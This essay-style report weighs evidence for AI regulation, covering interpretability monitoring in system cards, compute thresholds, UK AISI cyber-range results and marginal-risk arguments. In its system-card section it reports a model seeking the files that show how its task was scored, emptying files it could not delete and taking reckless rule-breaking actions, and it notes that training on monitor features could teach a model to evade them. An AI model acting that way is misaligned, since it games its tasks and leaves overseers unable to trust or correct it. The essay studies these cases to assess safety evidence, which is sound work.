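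Some sceptics go further than Nanda. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Christopher Potts replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability research has already improved several kinds of AI system. In 2013, for instance, two researchers used an interpretability method to find what was then the best available image classifier. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* disagrees with Nanda about deception, arguing that methods using a model's internal representations are more promising than monitoring its behaviour.

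Orgad and colleagues also argue that interpretability is already useful for some decisions. In one of their examples, researchers estimated how each piece of training data affected a robot's performance, removed those that hurt it, and got the best results yet with a third of the original data. In another, examining a medical model's activations may reveal that it relies too heavily on patients' demographics.

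The robot's engineers could see whether it performed better afterwards. No similar test exists for a claim that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, so Orgad and colleagues could be right about engineering decisions and Nanda right about deception.

### Interpretability in system cards

Developers report their safety tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company used a sparse autoencoder to monitor the model during training. Anthropic picked out features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. It periodically sampled records of the model's work and flagged those in which a feature was more active than in 99 percent of a comparison set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged records into groups. Anthropic filtered out the harmless groups, such as those in which the model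 was only reading about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

In one record, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that would show how its task was scored, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The label describes the kind of text that activates the feature and doesn't show that the model felt guilty. In both cases the behaviour was visible in the record, but the features showed reviewers where to look among far more records than they could read.

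This method can't establish that training was free of deception. The threshold compares records with a reference set, so it will flag about 1 percent of ordinary records even if none are dangerous. The method will also miss behaviour that activates none of the chosen features. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but never rewarded or penalised the model directly for its feature activations. That was wise, because such training could teach a model to avoid activating the features without changing its behaviour.

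Anthropic also trained a version of the model to describe activations in ordinary language. It warned that these descriptions may include invented details. But when a concept kept recurring, especially across several words, Anthropic treated that as solid evidence that the activations represented it. Repetition makes a random error less likely, but it doesn't rule out the model making the same mistake every time. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description.

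Before Anthropic's staff began using the model widely, teams that included interpretability researchers spent 24 hours checking whether it was safe. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment assessment, reports that they ran about 12 lines of assessment in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But the most worrying behaviours emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The teams also used methods other than interpretability, so this is a warning about short reviews in general, but including interpretability was not enough to make their finding reliable.

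Interpretability has been more useful for explaining bad behaviour once someone has found it. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations marked its reckless actions as transgressive. A model that breaks a rule it recognises probably needs different training, while one that doesn't recognise the rule may need clearer instructions. Later that year, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change was based on observed behaviour.

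### Legal duties to explain a decision

Several laws already require explanations, mostly for decisions about individuals. Orgad and colleagues cite Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects and requires safeguards such as a right to human intervention. They also cite Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which lets people seriously affected by certain high-risk AI systems ask the organisation that used the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. In the United States, lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Amodei notes that such rules keep opaque models out of mortgage assessments.

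None of these laws requires a map of a model's circuits. A bank might satisfy an applicant by telling her that it would have granted the loan if her income had been €5,000 higher. This is useful to her, and an auditor can check it by running the model again with the higher income.

But an explanation can be readable without being faithful to what actually produced the decision. If the bank asks a language model why it refused the loan, the model may produce a fluent reason that had no effect on the result. It might name the applicant's income when the real cause was her postcode, which is correlated with income. She would understand this explanation, but if she acted on it by getting a better-paid job, she would be refused again. Orgad and colleagues treat faithfulness and understandability as separate properties. An explanation in terms of layers and activations may be faithful but useless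 to her.

*Interpretability as Alignment* warns that "explanation theater" could undermine audits and create false confidence in a model's safety. A law that rewards readable explanations without testing them would encourage such theater. Even a faithful explanation would not always help the official who has to act on it, since research that Orgad and colleagues cite suggests that explanations don't reliably improve people's decisions.

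### What a law could ask for now

Where the law already requires an explanation, it could also require a test of whether the explanation is faithful. The organisation would predict what should happen to the decision if the reason it gave changed, make that change in a sample of cases and report how often the prediction failed. For a loan, it would vary income and postcode separately and together. Many organisations could do this without looking inside the model.

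Amodei opposed requiring companies to scan their models for hidden aims, at least for the time being, because it wasn't clear what a law should require them to do. He preferred making them disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. His reason still seems sound while methods give conflicting results and no agreed standard exists. But a regulator would learn very little from a general statement that a company "uses interpretability". A useful disclosure would list the concepts the company searched for, the parts of the model it examined, the interventions it tried, the simpler methods it used for comparison, and the searches that found nothing.

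A law could also require tests of how well investigators find flaws that the testers already know about. In an Anthropic exercise that Amodei describes, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams identified it, some using interpretability tools. A regulator could ask for the results of many such exercises, with and without the tools. If investigators found all 20 planted flaws in a set of exercises, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on their miss rate would still be about 14 percent. The miss rate for flaws that arise in training might be higher, because they may be harder to find than planted ones.

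A worrying internal finding could reasonably trigger a duty to investigate and to look for the same problem in the model's behaviour. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that internal evidence alone would convince other people that a model was deceptive, and a regulator defending a ban in court would face the same difficulty. A law shouldn't require proof that a dangerous mechanism is absent, because no developer could provide that proof. It also shouldn't let a developer drop other safeguards because a scan found nothing.

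## Why rules based on current evidence go out of date

According to the fragility argument, a rule based on today's evidence about AI will soon be wrong. The rule depends on a finding about present systems, such as how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model. AI systems change faster than rules, so the rule will soon restrict harmless models or miss dangerous ones until someone corrects it. People usually offer this argument as a reason to wait.

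### Testing the premises

Rules that name a number, a test or a technique encode findings, but general standards do so much less. SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm did not depend on what models could do in 2024, because a court would have judged the risk on the evidence available later. A duty to report serious incidents depends even less on current findings. But a general standard makes it harder for developers to know in advance whether they comply.

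How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on what it is about. A finding that a model can do something holds for as long as that model exists, but a finding that no model can do it may hold only until the next release. The largest trial of AI help for laboratory novices had this problem because developers released newer models before it ended. Findings about institutions tend to last longer. For example, developers will probably still know more than regulators about their own models in five years.

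Rules can change quickly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Casper and colleagues recount that President Trump overturned the order about 15 months after it was issued, when he took office in January 2025. The EU's AI Act is a statute, which is harder to change than an executive order, but the EU amended it a little over two years after passing it. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council approved the changes at the end of June.

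The American change followed an election. The European change postponed duties on high-risk AI systems, and its supporters spoke of simplification and competitiveness. Neither was a response to new test results. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding, but calls the changes to it "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU had only given itself more time. So governments can revise AI rules within a year or two, but the revisions may have little to do with the evidence.

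The argument is stronger when findings go out of date quickly relative to how often the government updates the rule. Suppose a finding has a 10 percent chance of going out of date each month, and the government updates the rule at fixed intervals and always gets it right. The table shows the share of time the rule would rest on an outdated finding. The last column shows the same share for a finding with a 1 percent monthly chance of going out of date.

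| Time between updates | Outdated, if 10% of findings expire each month | Outdated, if 1% of findings expire each month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19% | 2% |
| 1 year | 46% | 6% |
| 2 years | 65% | 12% |
| 3 years | 76% | 17% |

These rates are invented, but a rule that names an ability of current models is probably closer to the middle column, and a rule about how companies keep records is closer to the last. Whether an outdated rule is harmful depends on what it makes people do.

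### What compute thresholds stood in for

The standard example of a fragile rule is the compute threshold, which places duties on developers of models whose training used more than a set number of operations. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which means roughly that it could do harm on a large scale, and its developer has extra duties. Legislators use the number of operations as a proxy for a model's ability, and ability as a proxy for risk.

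A threshold based on the number of training operations is practical because developers can estimate that number before training starts, when there is no model to test. For an ordinary language model, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10^24 operations if it is trained on 10 trillion fragments, which is below the EU's threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 if it is trained on 20 trillion, which is above it. The threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. Ansari (2026) accepts in *Beyond Training* that this approach made sense when a few very long computations at a few large laboratories defined the state of the art.

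In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that fixed compute thresholds are shortsighted because the link between computing power and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The link changes partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. An ability that took 10^25 operations when the law passed would take only about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, so a model with that ability could fall below the threshold. To keep covering such models, the government would have to divide the threshold by nine. But suppose the largest training runs also grow fourfold each year. To single out only the few most advanced models, the government would have to multiply the threshold by 16 over the same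 two years. The two updated thresholds differ by a factor of 144. A government therefore has to decide whether it wants to cover a fixed level of ability or only the most advanced models before it can update a compute threshold.

Even people who favour strict limits on training compute disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which specify thresholds. Two of the four would prohibit training above 10^25 operations, while the other two would require only licensing or monitoring between 10^25 and 10^27. Some of this disagreement is probably about how much risk to accept, which better measurements would not resolve.

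### Computing at the time of use

A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it compute more when it answers, for example by reasoning at greater length or by producing many answers and picking the best. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can use these methods. UK AISI saw the effect in practice when it let Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview work with more text in a simulated attack. The model got further with the same training compute, and it was still improving at the limit of 100 million word fragments.

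Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay under a threshold, such as training a small existing model further or reusing parts of other models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that further training typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training. Ansari compares the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them imposes duties based on the computing used to run a model.

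Ansari concludes from this that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. This is right if "determines" means that nothing else matters. But training compute can still be informative, and Ansari keeps compute thresholds as a first screen for models that may need closer attention.

Regulators have changed less than the criticism might suggest. The American reporting threshold disappeared with the executive order, and Ansari still listed the EU's figure as 10^25 in September 2026. The larger change is that the European Commission can now do more than count operations. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

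In principle, the Commission could now judge a model by its tested abilities instead of its size. But Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff. They can't study every model closely, so they need a quick way to decide which to examine first.

### A crude trigger for light duties

Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for process regulation. If a law requires developers to register any model above a compute threshold, a badly chosen threshold will at worst make some companies do more paperwork than the government intended. The government also learns who is building large models. Casper and colleagues hold substantive regulation, such as a rule that stops a developer from releasing a model, to a higher standard. It needs careful analysis of costs and benefits, and criteria that can adapt.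 Citing Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), they suggest that even for substantive regulation, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well.

Invented figures can illustrate the difference in cost. If registration costs $50,000 and a threshold catches 20 harmless models a year, the waste is $1 million. If the threshold instead delays the release of those models, at $20 million each, the waste is $400 million. The threshold is equally inaccurate in both cases, but it needs much better evidence when it delays releases.

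This defence deals with harmless models above the threshold but doesn't address dangerous ones below it. A government can partly solve the second problem by setting the threshold low, since including too many models does little harm when the duty is light. In the earlier example, where the computing needed for an ability falls by two thirds each year, a threshold set at a ninth of the current figure would work for about two years longer. It would still miss a small model whose ability came mainly from further training or from heavy computing during use.

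### Reassuring findings expire too

Evidence that models are not dangerous also goes out of date. UK AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, and has had to keep building harder tests. Before April 2025, no model could complete its expert-level exercises, which each involve a separate skill. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

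The institute also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems. About a month later, in May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model had solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

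UK AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and its builders did not plant a way in. On 1 December, UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

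If the 12 runs were independent, the 95 percent lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under those conditions is about 78 percent. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Arithmetic partly explains such sudden jumps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and failure at any step ends it. A model with a 90 percent chance of success at each step will complete the attack only 3 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will complete the attack 72 percent of the time. Real models can often go back and try again, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows why an evaluator who counts only complete attacks may see almost none until shortly before a model succeeds regularly. Measuring partial progress gives more warning. Claude Opus 4.6 was already getting through an average of 16 steps of The Last Ones before any model had completed it.

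A second evaluator, Irregular, found a more gradual improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks involving real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy tasks and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones, but neither model solved any of the most difficult, "elite" tasks. This is still a large gain between two models from the same company, but a government that saw only the Zero Energy results might think the models had gone from no ability to near-complete mastery.

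### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

UK AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other limits from the technical report. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system to respond to an attack. The institute turned off a Windows security feature that was incompatible with the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, which is unusual for a modern organisation.

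A misconfigured router in the setup also helped the models by letting them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This weakens the claim that they can defeat a well-defended network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed, the misconfiguration explains less of the difference between the models.

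Other conditions may have led the results to understate what the models could do. UK AISI noted that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Measuring what a model can do also doesn't establish how much harm it will cause. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* described sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch had not led to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but the evidence covers only one level of ability over a few months, so it tells us little about the stronger models that followed.

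### Why fragility counts against permission as well

A decision not to regulate also rests on findings. Suppose that in April 2026 a government had decided not to require safeguards against AI attacks on industrial systems, because no model had beaten Cooling Tower. By mid-May, that reason would no longer have been true. Any objection to strict rules on the grounds that evidence goes out of date quickly therefore applies to this decision too.

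An outdated strict rule is easier to notice than an outdated decision not to act. A company will complain about a pointless duty, and there is a legal text to amend. If a government decides not to act, there may be no text to amend and no date by which anyone has to reconsider. The people a rule would have protected may not know that the evidence has changed.

One argument for waiting is that a legislature can still pass a law later, whereas a strict rule may drive away research that does not return after the rule is repealed. But some permissive decisions are also irreversible, such as letting a developer publish a model's weights.

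Reassuring findings about ability go out of date as models improve. Alarming findings about risk can also go out of date, either because defences improve or because the ability becomes so common that restricting one model makes little difference. If several freely available models can already break into a certain kind of network, a rule that keeps another one off the market adds little protection and may no longer be worth the burden, even if it made sense when only one company had such a model.

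Because evidence can go out of date, governments have reason to prefer decisions they can easily correct, and to arrange for someone to check them. The risk of outdated evidence doesn't settle whether to regulate, since evidence of danger and evidence of safety can both go out of date.

### Four ways to keep rules current

Other parts of government face the same difficulty. The UK Department for Education's *Evidence-informed policymaking and fast-changing technology* (2026) proposes eight principles for cases where technology changes faster than traditional research can provide definitive evidence. A working group of the department's Science Advisory Council developed them, with AI in education as one example. Officials dealing with riskier uses of AI will also sometimes have to decide before the research is complete. But schools can often try a tool and drop it if it does not help, while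 trial and error is unsafe when a failure could be catastrophic.

OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025) also favours adaptive policies for fast-moving technology, partly because slow regulatory change can hold up useful products. A government can make its AI rules adaptable in several ways, each of which gives up some certainty or accountability.

A legislature can set the purpose of a rule and let an agency change the numerical threshold. SB 1047 would have done this through its Board of Frontier Models. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block.

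Letting an agency change the threshold is quicker than passing a new law, but it gives developers less certainty. A company might plan a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars and see the threshold change halfway through. The agency can avoid this by applying the new threshold only to runs that start after a notice period, though this delays the update's effect. Delegation also gives unelected officials more power over who must comply, and the companies that know most about the subject have a strong interest in influencing them. Published reasons and a legislative veto help hold officials accountable, but the agency also needs enough staff to work out what the new threshold should be.

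A law can set a date by which someone must review a rule, while leaving the rule in force in the meantime. Developers lose little certainty this way, and publishing the review lets voters see whether the government knew that a rule was out of date. But the government doesn't have to act on the review.

Annual reviews may also be too slow. In the invented example above, a rule based on a fast-expiring finding was outdated 46 percent of the time even with perfect yearly updates. A legislature could therefore require an extra review whenever a model first passes a specified test. If the first success on The Last Ones had triggered a review in April 2026, officials would have had several months to reconsider their assumptions before the Zero Energy results. Companies do something similar when they tie safeguards to capability thresholds.

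**Sunset clauses.** If a sunset clause covers a whole rule and not just a test, the rule expires unless legislators renew it, so those who want to keep it bear the burden of proof. This is useful if bad laws would otherwise last for decades. But a good rule may lapse because the legislature is deadlocked. Developers may also put off spending on compliance if they expect the rule to expire soon.

Sunset clauses usually apply to restrictions, but findings that justify exemptions can go out of date just as fast, so a government could put sunset clauses on exemptions too. For example, it might exempt a type of model from testing for 18 months because current versions perform poorly on dangerous tasks. The exemption would then end unless the regulator renewed it based on new results.

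**Duties tied to the developer.** A law can also apply to companies instead of individual models, for instance to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing AI. Such a company would have to assess and report on its work whatever the size of each model, so its models would stay covered even if they were trained more efficiently or relied more on computing at the time of use. The company would know well in advance whether the law covers it, and the regulator would know whom to hold responsible.

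The spending figure will also go out of date, since capable models may become cheaper to build, but it doesn't depend directly on how much computing any particular ability needs. It will sometimes cover a large company whose models are harmless, which is tolerable if the duties are light. A more serious problem is that it would miss a small company that took a powerful model someone else had published, trained it further and removed its safeguards for a tiny fraction of $1 billion. To cover that company, the law would need a separate duty based on what its model can do, which would again require tests that stay up to date.

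## The case for requiring strong evidence before binding rules

The fragility argument is a poor reason for waiting, since it also counts against decisions not to regulate. People who want strong evidence before governments pass binding rules have a better argument, which rests on four premises:

1. Binding rules on AI have real costs.
2. Governments should respond to the risk that AI adds to what already exists, and for most dangers nobody has measured this.
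3. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to stand in for the missing measurements.
4. If evidence of serious danger appears, society can respond then, and it can strengthen its general defences in the meantime.

If the first three premises are true, a strict law has real drawbacks and a benefit nobody can estimate. The law could still be worth passing, because the benefit might be enormous. Waiting is reasonable only if the fourth premise is also true, so someone can accept the first three and still reject the conclusion.

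### What binding rules cost

The most obvious drawback of restricting AI systems is losing the good they would have done. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado mentions cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. He suggests that the best policy for human welfare may be to invest aggressively in AI. Casado is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and welcomed the veto of SB 1047.

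Rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A law that costs $2 million a year to comply with would take up 20 percent of the budget of a startup that spends $10 million a year, but 0.02 percent for a company that spends $10 billion. Casado's firm, a16z, argues that uncertainty about future rules already discourages open releases and pushes researchers towards Chinese models.

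Legislatures also have limited attention, and one that spends its session on human extinction may never address fraud. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, tells readers to treat technology executives' apocalyptic warnings as misdirection.

These costs depend heavily on the rule. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which a startup with a $10 million budget could not have built. Casado's examples are mostly specialised systems that the bill did not mainly target. Opponents can reply that startups build on large models published by other companies, and would suffer if those companies stopped publishing them for fear of lawsuits. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how companies would behave under a law that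 never took effect, and people who demand strong evidence of AI's dangers should want some evidence for this prediction too.

### Marginal risk

If a model explains how a dangerous virus spreads and an encyclopedia gives the same explanation, restricting the model achieves little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a six-step procedure for models whose weights anyone can download:

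1. Name the threat and the people who might carry it out.
2. Describe how much of this harm happens without such models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the models make things worse.
5. Ask how easily new defences could cope.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for fake sexual images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models let non-experts make them of a specific person, sometimes on a phone. Victims had already suffered clear harm, and good defences were hard to find. The researchers judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already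 had tools for this, the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for it, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

The method can find that a risk is serious, so it isn't just a way to delay rules. Casado uses the term differently. For him, marginal risk means a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy, as internet worms once did, and he thinks governments should keep existing rules until they understand it. If AI tripled the number of successful phishing frauds, that would be a large marginal risk under the researchers' definition, but it might not count as one at all under Casado's, because fraud isn't new. He presents his position as one that leading academics had already proposed, but his test is much harder to pass than theirs.

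The lack of a measurement also doesn't show that the marginal risk is zero. Kapoor and colleagues write that the incomplete studies are not necessarily flawed, only insufficient to demonstrate added risk. More than two years later, in November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools. A government that won't act until somebody has measured the marginal risk may therefore wait a long time, and meanwhile those who call for rules bear the burden of proof. The natural reply is that governments should pay for the measurements. The Active Site trial shows that this is possible, but also that an expensive trial can produce imprecise results.

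The choice of baseline causes a further difficulty. If each new open model raises some risk by 10 percent over the previous one, every release looks nearly harmless, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was. An evaluator can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2022. But even a perfect comparison covers only dangers someone has thought of, and Kapoor and colleagues say their procedure does not account for "unknown unknowns".

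### Forecasts of catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasts can't fill the gap in evidence. They consider three ways to justify a probability.

No past event is much like human extinction caused by AI, so its risk can't be estimated the way an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid larger than any they have seen hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how size relates to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Estimates therefore depend on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In a tournament in late 2022, forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance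 that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers very close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the essay that track records are a poor guide to whose estimates of rare disasters to trust. They compare two hypothetical forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probability of a disaster is one in a million, the second forecaster overstates it by a factor of 10,000. Such questions are rare in an ordinary mix, so the error barely affects that forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two answer different sets of questions, each would need to answer about a hundred million before the better one had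 a 95 percent chance of scoring higher under a common (logarithmic) scoring rule.

This problem is less serious if both forecasters answer the same questions, because luck then affects their scores almost equally and only questions about events with a true chance below the floor separate them. With a floor of ε, and true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean and variance of the better forecaster's lead per question are both about ε²/4. Telling the two apart then takes about 11/ε² questions, or roughly 100,000 for a floor of 1 percent. About 1,000 would be enough if every question were about an event with a true chance below 1 percent. Somebody could run such a contest, although skill at forecasting floods or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

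Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, to be legitimate, a democratic government that limits people's freedom must give them a reason they can examine. In their view, a risk estimate that its own author cannot explain does not meet that standard. They think governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

A reader commented beneath the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about the probability they call unknowable. In a footnote, they reply to a related worry by saying that only those who want to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates. This view of the burden of proof is coherent, but it comes from a principle about liberty, and the weakness of the forecasts doesn't support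 it. Someone who thinks AI companies are exposing the public to a danger it never agreed to could also argue on principle that the burden falls on the companies.

Some decisions are possible even when probability estimates are unreliable. A cheap measure may be worth adopting even at the lowest estimate, and a very expensive one may not be worth it even at the highest. Disagreement about the probabilities matters only for measures in between, though these include many of the ones legislators debate.

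Experts still disagreed in 2026. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 percent. In a November debate, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that rapid AI progress would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 percent. But both agreed that society needs a serious plan in either case, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

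### Whether society can catch up

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) gives a more general reason for patience. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. Thompson (2026) writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that new technologies have often gone through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation imposed order, as American meatpacking and coal mining did.

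Meanwhile, society can become more resilient. If companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers' orders, biological attacks become harder to carry out, with or without AI. More secure software helps keep out human hackers as well as AI agents. Such measures can be worth their cost even if AI adds no risk, so justifying them takes much less evidence about AI than justifying a ban on releasing a model.

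But the coal industry is an uncomfortable example, because the evidence that led to safety laws included miners' deaths. Waiting for harm is tolerable only if the early harms are small enough to recover from and lawmakers can keep up with the technology. Transformer warned in 2024 that if a government waits until a model crosses a danger threshold, legislation might take another 24 months. By comparison, less than eight months passed between the first success on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulation of a weakly defended network, and the announcement that models had beaten AISI's hardest cyber range.

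Governments can sometimes move faster. In early May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the US administration called in the chief executives of five companies and proposed mandatory testing before release, modeled on drug approval. CPPPE's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* describes the proposal and presents the instinct behind it as understandable. The episode somewhat supports the fourth premise, because officials reacted to evidence within weeks. But the proposal could not protect anyone until it became a rule, and an administration with a plan ready could have used those weeks to put it into effect.

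### Three versions of the demand

How heavily the case relies on its premises depends on what someone wants evidence for. In the strictest version, a government should make no new rules until it has observed the harm. Casado comes close to this when he dismisses the discussion of marginal risk as "research questions and hypotheticals", although he asks for understanding rather than observed harm. The strictest version requires the fourth premise to hold even for catastrophes, where it is least plausible.

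Its idea of evidence is also too narrow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at Newsom's request after the veto, counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. Governments can use such methods to assess a risk before harm occurs, as they do when they test whether a building can withstand an earthquake.

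Bommasani, Arora and fifteen others (2024) make a more modest demand in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They want a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. They also call for more transparency, an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real misuse, and a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses. They expect much riskier models in the near future and want the warning system "as soon as possible", so they are not asking governments to wait. The weak point is that they never define "highly committal". The term surely covers a ban on releasing a model and surely excludes a duty to report incidents, but opponents of a yearly outside audit could claim that it covers audits too.

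In July 2025, Bommasani and 19 other scholars published a third version of the argument in *Science*, adding that governments must produce evidence faster. Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that the aim was to avoid being "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". The paper doesn't repeat the call for a high standard. It recommends that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers.

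The Science paper uses the first International AI Safety Report to sort risks by how much evidence there is for them. It treats scams, non-consensual sexual images, child sexual abuse material, unreliable answers, bias and privacy violations as harms that AI already causes. There was only partial evidence for large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and experts' predictions about them differed widely. The paper takes this disagreement as a reason to look for evidence faster.

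This third version is the strongest because it doesn't depend on evidence turning up by itself. It also allows governments to require tests and disclosure while the evidence is weak, so the two sides then disagree only about measures that stop companies from doing something.

### The call for expert consensus

Somebody still has to judge when the evidence is strong enough. Casado told Fortune (2024) that he was biased as a venture capitalist and should be a voice in the debate but not drive it. He hoped academics and technologists would inform policymakers instead. But academics disagree too. The Science paper therefore recommends that governments help experts form a consensus, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes doing this at NeurIPS, an AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024.

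He suggests a standing working group, a track for policy papers, and debates with audience surveys before and after. The group might begin with two technical questions that hold up legislation: which model evaluations can be trusted, and what should determine which companies a law covers. He takes the IPCC as his model. Its authors argue until they agree instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the disagreement and express uncertainty in standard terms tied to probability ranges. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

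Bommasani admits that the search for consensus leads the IPCC to focus on quantified, expected outcomes, so its reports may leave out or play down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus process would probably work worst on the risks that SB 1047 addressed. If a government required consensus before acting, a determined minority of experts could block any rule on those risks.

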